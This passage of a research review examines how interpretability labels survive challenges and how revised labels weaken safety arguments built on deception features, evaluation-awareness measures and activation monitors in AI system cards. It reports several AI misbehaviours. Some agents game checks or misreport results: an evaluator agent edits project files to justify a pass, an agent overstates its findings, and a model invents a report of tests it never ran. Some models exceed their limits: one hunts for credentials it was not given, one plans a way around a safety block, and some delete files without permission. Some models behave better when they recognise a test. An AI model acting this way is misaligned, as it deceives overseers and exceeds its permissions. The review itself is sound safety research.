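| Truth direction | Direction | That the probe reads truth and not some other property | Refuted for the idea behind CCS, narrowed for probes trained on labelled statements | Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann | None |
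| Automatic label | SAE feature | That the label predicts when the feature activates | Some labels refuted, others narrowed | Ronge and colleagues, Karne | None for the labels as a group |

In every case, part of the original claim survived, which partly explains why the labels persist. A researcher who writes that induction heads continue repeated text has no reason to change the label. It is harder to explain why people still make the stronger claims, such as the claim that knowledge neurons store facts.

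### Five explanations

Names like "knowledge neuron" and "truth direction" contain the disputed conclusion, so anyone who uses them repeats the claim. The name "induction head" does not mention in-context learning, so researchers could drop the larger claim about in-context learning and keep the name. Papers from 2026 still repeat both that claim and the one about knowledge neurons, which suggests that the wording of names does not explain why claims persist. A name that contains a conclusion can also make a correction more likely. "Negative name mover" became visibly wrong once it was clear that L10H7 does not act only on names.

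The explanation that later papers dropped hedges fits some of the cases better. Some later papers left out Olsson and colleagues' "might" or Marks and Tegmark's warning about other model families. But Radford and colleagues stated their strongest claim about the sentiment neuron without a hedge, and Tigges and colleagues still cited only the weaker part of it.

Knowledge neurons and SAE features also came with useful tools, such as Dai's search method and Neuronpedia. People who rely on a tool may repeat the account that came with it, and no comparable tool depended on the name "negative name mover". But Hase's results suggest that ROME does not depend on the storage claim, so its users could drop that claim without losing anything. A useful tool may therefore be a better explanation for why people keep citing a paper than for why they repeat a particular claim from it.

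A replacement name seems to help but is not enough. Neither "token expression patterns" nor "query localization" has displaced "knowledge neuron" in the 2026 papers discussed above. "Function-vector head" did better, perhaps because it names different heads from "induction head", so researchers can use both terms.

The last explanation, that challenges go unnoticed because they come from another community, fits L10H7 but not truth directions or induction heads. The original paper on L10H7 and the challenge to it shared an author. But the critics of truth directions also cooperated with the people they criticised, and that label persists. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the paper that named the name movers and the main challenge to induction heads, so that challenge hardly came from outside the field. It also reached beyond a small circle, since Trott (2025), writing from a department of cognitive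 science, cites it in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* when noting the debate about in-context learning.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, because five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways. The one label that was clearly replaced had a critic from the original team, a successor name and no tool that depended on it, so that case cannot show which of these factors mattered. All six cases are also well-known labels that somebody challenged, which leaves out labels that researchers quietly abandoned or never tested. Isolating the effect of a successor name would require comparing many challenges of similar strength, some with a new name and some without.

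### Two audits of wording

Strong wording could contribute to several of these explanations, and two groups tried to measure how common it is. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. For each claim, they compared the rung of Pearl's ladder that the method can reach with the rung that the wording implies:

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

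On Pearl's causal ladder, probing gives evidence on rung 1 (association) and patching on rung 2 (intervention), but words such as "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit" put a claim on rung 3 (counterfactual). A researcher who trains a probe and writes that a model "encodes" grammatical number is therefore making a claim two rungs above the evidence. The gap is one rung when a researcher patches some heads and calls them "the circuit".

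Of the 185 claims with a score, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% had a gap of 2. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the brevity of abstracts does not explain them. Only three of the 99 claims with a gap have an explicit hedge recorded in the annotation notes. This suggests that later authors often had no hedge to drop when they repeated a claim, although the notes could be missing hedges from elsewhere in the paper.

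A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and coded the claims. People set the definitions, and the team checked 43 claims against the original papers. Seven models, including Opus, then coded all the claims again. Their agreement about the wording was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The models found a gap in between 34% and 66% of claims. Opus found one in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested only on conventional wording, and leaving those out lowers the main figure to 47%.

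Whether a claim counts as overstated can depend on such choices. The coding rules put "encodes" on rung 3, but a checklist for authors in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which is rung 1. The researcher with the probe has not overstated anything by the checklist's standard.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how a reader could interpret a sentence, not whether the finding is correct. One of their examples of strong wording comes from a paper whose findings several groups have replicated. Strong wording was most common in papers on circuits, the area that produced the label "negative name mover". That label was later revised, so strong wording does not by itself prevent a revision.

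In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found that none of the 30 papers they examined had a section devoted to "identification assumptions", the conditions under which an experiment would support a causal claim. For a patching experiment on L7H3, one such condition is that the patch does not switch on a normally dormant route.

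The two coders behind that result read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed a section in the main text. A smaller audit is more informative because one coder searched the main texts of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, but six discussed some of their assumptions.

Lin and Liu also counted papers that offer a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, in place of an argument that the score identifies the mechanism. Of the 30 papers, 19 did this under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a lenient one. The practice was least common in work on activation patching (two of seven papers), and Lin and Liu attribute this to earlier warnings about misleading patches. If they are right, those warnings changed how people work. But the paper with the best-known warning was itself classed as patching research in the smaller audit.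 If the same is true in the larger sample, critics' own papers may account for part of the difference.

A paper can also test an assumption without devoting a section to it. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that their name-completion circuit includes every pathway, but Wang and colleagues had tested this with their incompleteness score and published the large failures. Lin and Liu also write that Bricken and colleagues assumed their features were basic units, although Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether the features were more than a convenient description.

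### A conference track for refutations

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which usually have no editors who can attach a correction to a paper or force its retraction. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the largest conferences review and publish critiques of earlier papers. Reviewers would apply standards written for critiques, the criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it disputes.

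Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the existing channels for criticising published research work poorly. Blog posts and social media offer no independent review and favour people with large followings. A critique in the online journal *Distill* has about 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes. One researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but he described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.

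Critics might object that important refutations already appear in the main tracks, that a special track for them would attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can themselves be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers often show little interest in critiques, and that strict criteria and responses from the original authors would limit abuse and error.

For interpretability labels, the objection about existing channels is partly right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda published their challenge to patching at ICLR, one of the largest conferences, and other challenges in the table also appeared as papers. In economics, formal comments published in the same journal as the original paper still went mostly uncited. A new track alone might therefore change little, but if the original paper's page linked to the challenge, everyone who opened the paper there would see the link.

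NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track. It now partly meets the proposal by letting authors submit main-track papers under the heading "Negative Results" (NeurIPS, 2026). The reviewing guidelines require such a paper to be surprising and to change the understanding of an important question, but not to offer a solution. A researcher can therefore challenge a label without proposing a better one. However, a result showing that a label holds only for some inputs may not be surprising enough.

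The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, has also become an official NeurIPS track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says failed replications are as valuable as confirmations. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls the arrangement an experiment and limits it to studies of work published since 2025, which excludes the papers that introduced the labels in the table. The journal TMLR reviews and publishes the studies, so they do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. Neither announcement mentions adding a link from the original paper to the reproducibility study. The first presentations are due at the conference in Sydney, which opens on December 6, 2026.

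Software engineering has a precedent for publishing replications and negative results. The *Call for Papers* for ICPC 2027, a conference on how people understand programs, has a track for them and invites authors to describe the failed attempts behind their published successes.

### Stating assumptions and keeping loose names

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to list its assumptions in a numbered section. They also want authors to test each core assumption, show how violating it would change the conclusions, or say what finding would count against it. Joshi and colleagues propose a less demanding checklist, in which authors state which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

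One objection is that interpretability is engineering and does not need the rules of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language. Another objection is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field. They reply that they ask researchers to disclose only the assumptions their experiments already depend on. They accept that disclosure sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for substance. This risk is hard to dismiss, particularly because they supply templates for authors to copy.

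Loose names are easier to defend in a young field than unstated assumptions. Researchers who name a component early do not know how far its role extends, so a precise name may prove wrong sooner than a vague one. "Negative name mover" fitted only the task on which researchers first studied attention head L10H7, whereas "induction head" was loose enough to cover the heads that match meanings, which researchers found later.

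Readers outside the field are the most likely to be misled, because they cannot tell how loosely a name is meant. Authors could help them by defining the name when they use it, for example by writing "induction heads, meaning heads that pass the test on random tokens".

Some researchers care more about whether a description helps with a practical task than whether it is exactly right. Joshi and colleagues associate this view with Nanda and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed judging interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success matters only if it transfers to the real goal, and that this transfer depends on having found the right structure inside the model.

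### Testing a label in other models

Labels often spread from the model in which researchers found a component to models they never examined. Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have the same component. A head's number is no guide, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. L7H3 would probably do something different if the researcher trained the model again from another random starting point. Trott therefore proposes five ways in which components could correspond:

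- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they occur at a similar depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar stage of training.
- Relation: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configuration: their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

To try out the scheme, Trott measured how strongly heads attend to the previous token. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

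*R* = [1 / (*n* − 1)] Σ<sub>i=2</sub><sup>n</sup> *A*<sub>i,i−1</sub>

If the last four tokens of a five-token sentence give 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 of their attention to the previous token, *R* is the average, 0.8. Trott calculated *R* for nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters.

Heads with high previous-token scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes, slightly earlier and more strongly in the larger models. The layer they appeared in varied much more than the timing, even between runs of the same model. Claims about when previous-token heads form therefore generalise across these models, but not claims about which layer contains them. Trott studied only small models trained on the same data, and measured only the heads' attention, not whether the models use what these heads copy.

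Trott argues that even if automated methods could soon examine every new model from scratch, researchers would still need to generalise, because they would need a way to describe how the models resemble one another. A practical difficulty is that few developers release several training runs of a model.

Trott considers "induction head" a good candidate for a label that generalises, partly because induction heads belong "by definition" to a circuit with a previous-token head. That is true of the induction heads in the 2021 circuit, but other heads that pass the behavioural test may not belong to such a circuit. The same label can therefore apply to heads that behave alike but work through different mechanisms.

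### Automated replication

AI agents could reduce the time it takes to test old claims. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report, reruns its code, and checks whether the findings extend to new models or inputs. They tried it on 10 projects by people and 20 by AI research agents. Its verdicts matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures the judges had identified and reported 51 more. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The human judges took 2.2 hours per project on average, and MechEvalAgent usually took an hour or less.

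The 51 extra failures may overstate its advantage. Each project had only one human judge, all the judges had co-written the paper, and a failure in any of three automated runs counted. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

One of the AI-written projects was a replication of the name-completion circuit. The circuit the research agent found kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for the original, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on published work it had memorised. MechEvalAgent caught the contradiction between the result and the conclusion, but the example shows how automation could entrench a label, because a model trained on papers that use the label may repeat their conclusion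 even when its own results contradict it.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Mechanist* by giving their system only the main claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers and having it design and run its own experiments. Human experts gave it average scores of 83% to 92% for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. These scores don't measure how many of the claims held up. They also depend partly on whether the system's conclusion matches the original paper's or plausibly explains the difference, so only a failed replication needs an explanation.

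Mechanist also produces new labels. In Pythia-1B, it identified "belief heads" using prompts that, for example, say James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then ask where it takes place. Setting one head to zero lowered the model's accuracy about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34. Setting three others to zero lowered its accuracy about the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised its accuracy about James's belief to 1.00. These results alone would also fit one head that copies a place name from the prompt and three that suppress such copying, much like L10H7. Wang, Fang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "belief" operationally and do not imply consciousness, but others can easily reuse the label without that explanation.

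## What revised labels do to safety arguments

Developers now use labelled components as evidence about whether a model is safe. Someone who wants to show that a model did not deceive its users could argue from a feature labelled "deception":

1. The feature is active whenever the model deceives someone.
2. This holds for the version of the model, and the kinds of input, in question.
3. The feature was quiet on these inputs.
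4. So the model did not deceive anyone on them.

The third statement is a measurement, but the first two depend on the label, and a challenge can remove either of them from the argument. Refuting the label removes the first, and narrowing it may remove the second, as when a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fails to respond to a sentence in Serbian. A challenge can also show that other components carry the same information, as Donnelly and Roegiest did for the sentiment neuron. A model could then deceive without activating the feature, even if the feature activated only during deception.

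Barez and colleagues warn about a related mistake, in which a team examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no "deception circuit" and reports that none exists, although one could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating what the team examined, for example that it found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. A search that uses an SAE could also miss a mechanism that exists in the model, because the SAE only approximates the model and may rebuild its activations by a different route.

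### How much a quiet feature proves

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model deceives throughout a set of tasks. If the label "deception" is right, the feature misses 20% of deceptive replies and is quiet on 95% of honest ones. If the label is wrong, the feature has nothing to do with deception and is quiet on 95% of replies of either kind. When the team's confidence in the label is *c*, the chance that the feature is quiet on a deceptive reply is

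effective miss rate = *c* × 0.20 + (1 − *c*) × 0.95

After one quiet reading, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is deceptive:

| Confidence in the label | Effective miss rate | Probability of deception after a quiet reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 42.5% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 65% | 7.1% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% |

More readings help less than one might expect, because repeating the measurement cannot reduce doubt about the label. If misses are independent, a correctly labelled feature would miss ten deceptive replies in a row only about one time in ten million. But for a team that is 70% confident in the label, ten quiet readings lower the probability of deception only to 3.2%, because the label may be wrong.

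The 20% miss rate is uncertain too, because researchers have to measure it on cases they already know to be deceptive. Suppose 80% of deceptive replies in real use resemble those cases, while the other 20% are of a new kind and the feature misses 70% of them. The true miss rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, but researchers could not learn this from the original test.

### Evaluation awareness in recent system cards

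Developers report their tests of a model in a system card. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models extensively use evidence from the models' internals, much of it about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model assigns the score, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A score of 6 or higher means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

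cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit's results.

Researchers can estimate the effect without an internal label. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative. The experiment also measures how the model responds when told about a test, whereas the internal readings are meant to show how often it suspects one unprompted.

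Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports readings from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. An investigator based on Claude looked for descriptions that differed from what the model wrote or went beyond it. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, which people reviewed.

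One group is labeled "fabrication awareness". In one of its examples, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model had no tool for running code. The autoencoder described the activations at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

The transcript alone proves that the report was false. The label adds the claim that the model represented the report as false, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. This claim is harder to establish because the autoencoder may have inferred the fabrication from facts in the activations, such as the lack of a tool, when the model itself did not.

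Anthropic gives no error rate for the readings in this part of the card, and the only research paper it cites there is the one that introduced the method. But it draws only a modest conclusion from the readings, that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and other monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the patterns are in the released model. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

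Two Anthropic system cards from June 2026 rely on evidence from the models' internals in their summaries. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive".

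*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post about another 2026 card, notes that the models that evaluate Claude come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the pipeline for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that this and other problems make some of the verdicts more confident than the methods warrant, but it does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

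### Features for manipulation, guilt and risk

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detail about individual labels. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and distress.

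During training, the researchers flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped these transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most concerning of the remaining transcripts. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored.

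This use of the features does not depend much on their labels. If the "strategic manipulation" feature actually responded to any search for hidden files, a transcript it flagged would still be worth reading, and the reader could see what the model did. The pipeline provides much weaker evidence about the transcripts it did not flag, because Anthropic does not say what share of bad episodes the pipeline caught.

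Another example does depend on the label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore a restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong, and that this could lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. If the feature responds only to breaking a rule, or to stories about guilt, the episode is a minor workaround and this worry has little support.

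Anthropic narrowed its own labels after comparing methods. When a safety check blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a program, the model planned a way around the block, and features for secrecy and policy violation activated. But verbal descriptions of the activations suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features indicated that the model was getting around a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong.

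Steering experiments gave a further reason for caution. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Both strengthening and weakening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour. With the feature strengthened, the model identified the danger and refused more often, and with it weakened, the model did not generate the idea of searching. In other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, while greater strengthening led to refusal.

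Anthropic suggests that such features carry both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. If so, a label such as "unsafe code" may describe a feature correctly, but a monitor may still be unable to use it to determine whether the model is about to act or refuse. Individual features also often changed in their effects during the later stages of training, so a label tested on one version of a model may not predict the feature's effects in the next.

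### Directions for emotions

The same card uses emotion vectors, which Anthropic built by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. To test their effects, the researchers took transcripts in which an earlier version of the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times with a vector added.

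Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more likely, while adding "frustration" or "paranoia" vectors made them less likely. The model did less thinking before acting with the positive vectors and more with the negative ones. In transcripts without steering, positive vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, since the experiments and the ordinary transcripts show the same pattern. But someone who knew only the labels might well have expected a relaxed model to be safer. Anthropic calls the result somewhat unexpected and compares it to the way people in a bad mood ruminate and hesitate to act. That explanation assumes the vectors work like human emotions, which a developer who only wants fewer deleted files doesn't need to assume.

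### Two measures of evaluation awareness

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness mainly with a verbaliser made from an earlier version of the model. After removing audit scenarios that openly mention testing, the researchers found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. They found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company. This control shows that the verbaliser does not describe everything as a test. Anthropic adds that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real high-stakes situations, which its audits often imitate.

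The researchers also built a direction from the average difference between prompts whose text identified them as tests and similar prompts whose text did not. The direction was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. Anthropic was more confident in cases that both methods flagged, and published four, all within the direction's top 5%. A few shared cases are weak evidence on their own, because about 5% of the verbaliser's cases would fall in that top 5% even if the two measures were unrelated.

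Anthropic warns that verbalisers can invent details, and treats a concept as solid evidence only if it comes up consistently. The card cites the papers that introduced the methods it uses, but none of the challenges to feature labels discussed earlier. Some of Anthropic's own findings agree with those challenges, so the omission matters less for the card's cautions than for readers who want to know how common such errors are.

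The label "evaluation awareness" covers two different measurements, so the 7.6% for Mythos Preview cannot be compared with the 43% for Mythos 5.2. The 7.6% is the share of turns that show any sign of awareness, while the 43% is the share of whole transcripts in which awareness seems to have influenced a choice.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

If a model behaves just as well when researchers suppress a direction labelled as recognition of tests, its good behaviour probably does not depend on recognising tests.

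The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on inhibiting and probing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

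The rise shows that the 0% was fragile, whatever the vector represents. But the vector must represent the model's suspicion of a test, and little else, for the 8% to estimate how the model would behave without that suspicion. If the vector also represents general caution, subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would not otherwise occur. This is a realistic possibility because one of the study's evaluation-related features was labelled "AI safety", as Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. If the vector represents only part of the suspicion, the true rate could instead be higher than 8%.

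In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Anthropic warned that this result was confounded, because the model could often recognise tests without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside reviewer, quoted the warning in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Anthropic also published a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6. The report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the independent evaluator METR reviewed the report and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of the model that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial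 further experiments. Internal measurements could help, but only if researchers can show that those measurements detect awareness the model does not state.

### Which arguments need a true label

The examples use labels in several ways, and a revision affects some much more than others:

| Use | What has to be true | What a revised label can change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts for people to read | Flagged transcripts contain more problems than others | Little, because people judge the transcripts |
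| Treating a quiet feature as evidence of absence | The feature misses few cases of this kind in this version of the model | The expected miss rate on untested cases |
| Explaining what a model knew or intended | The feature means what its label says | The explanation itself |
| Suppressing a state to see how the model behaves without it | The direction carries that state and little else | What the experiment measured |
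| Removing a fact by editing the component that holds it | No other component can supply the fact | Whether the fact is gone |

Barez and colleagues give an example of the last of these uses. A model has a hidden flaw that makes it reveal an administrator's password after a special trigger. To remove the flaw, a developer uses causal tracing to find the layer that "stores" the association, then edits that layer with ROME so that the model stops before giving the password. Hase's results suggest that this edit may work even if tracing picks the wrong layer. But Chen's results on different phrasings suggest that the association may remain even if the edit works on one prompt. The developer would have to test other prompts, and the word "stores" makes that seem less necessary than it is.

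In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the bank Barclays, built a monitor that reads an AI agent's activations just before it acts and estimates whether it needs an outside tool and how risky its next action is. A probe on the ordinary activations predicted both better than a probe on SAE features. The researchers still preferred the SAE probe, because a person reviewing an alert can see which labelled features caused it.

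That preference makes sense only if the labels are good. Reviewers can rely on an alert from the ordinary probe without a label, as long as the probe has a record of success on similar cases. If a reviewer uses a feature's name to decide what went wrong, a wrong name can lead to the wrong repair, and the monitor's lower accuracy has brought no benefit. When Tatsat and Shater set features to zero and the monitor's verdict changed, they were careful to treat this as evidence about the monitor, not about what causes the agent's choices.

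### The pragmatic position

Nanda and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that researchers should judge their methods by objective tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. Success on a good task would convince the researcher of progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example of simple steering working better than complex methods.

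The team reached this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but later found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from finding that probes on SAE features generalised less well than ordinary probes. On this view, revising a label does little harm as long as the tool still passes its test.

The main difficulty is that tools can fail on inputs unlike those used to test them. Barez and colleagues point out that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks and produce no error message when they stop working. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether a chosen measure improves. A commenter on the pragmatic proposal feared that focusing on foreseeable benefits would discourage fundamental discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority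 of progress comes from gradual improvements.

If researchers knew that a feature was active whenever a model deceived someone, they could trust it in situations they had never tested. But they can test a label, like a detector, on only a limited number of cases, and even careful explanations can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned a type of abstract algebra. One team explained the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Requiring true labels therefore does not solve the problem of new inputs, though understanding a mechanism may help researchers predict where a detector is likely to fail.

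Barez and colleagues recommend monitoring how well such tools work in actual use and combining them with behavioural safeguards, so that one can catch what the other misses. This works best for problems that eventually become visible, such as an agent calling the wrong tool. If a model deceives successfully, a developer may never learn that the detector missed it. The pragmatic approach is therefore more convincing for problems where researchers can collect realistic examples than for those, such as deception, where they most need to rely on the label.

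### Correcting a published label

Suppose a developer reports that a "deception" feature flagged 12 transcripts, in which people found three real problems, and did not activate on 10,000 others. Later work shows that the feature responds mainly to fiction about deception. The three problems are still real, but the feature's inactivity on the other 10,000 transcripts is no longer good evidence that the model was honest in them. A useful correction would give the new label, withdraw the conclusion about honesty and, if the developer still has the transcripts, report the results of running a better detector on them.

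Anthropic could make such corrections through the changelogs it already adds to its cards after publication. Two days after releasing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected a description of some results, the model's name on several charts and the settings for one test. It also corrected a token limit in the Claude Opus 4.8 card and benchmark scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. Nobody appears to have amended a published card because the label of a feature or direction proved wrong or too broad.

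The closest case is a change of name. Until April 2026, Anthropic called its verbaliser an "activation oracle". In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explained that it had changed the name to distinguish its training method from one that other researchers had introduced under the old name. The old name remains in the amended Opus 4.6 card, but this does little harm because the change of name did not alter any conclusion.

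If a label turned out to be wrong, correcting it only in the next model's card would not help people who rely on the old card. Developers also reuse methods across cards, as Anthropic did when it used its Opus 5 pipeline for Mythos 5.1, so an uncorrected mistake could affect several models. Outsiders would find it hard to discover the mistake themselves. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic shows strongly activating examples beside the names of many features, so readers can question a name, but they would need access to the model's activations to test it on new inputs.
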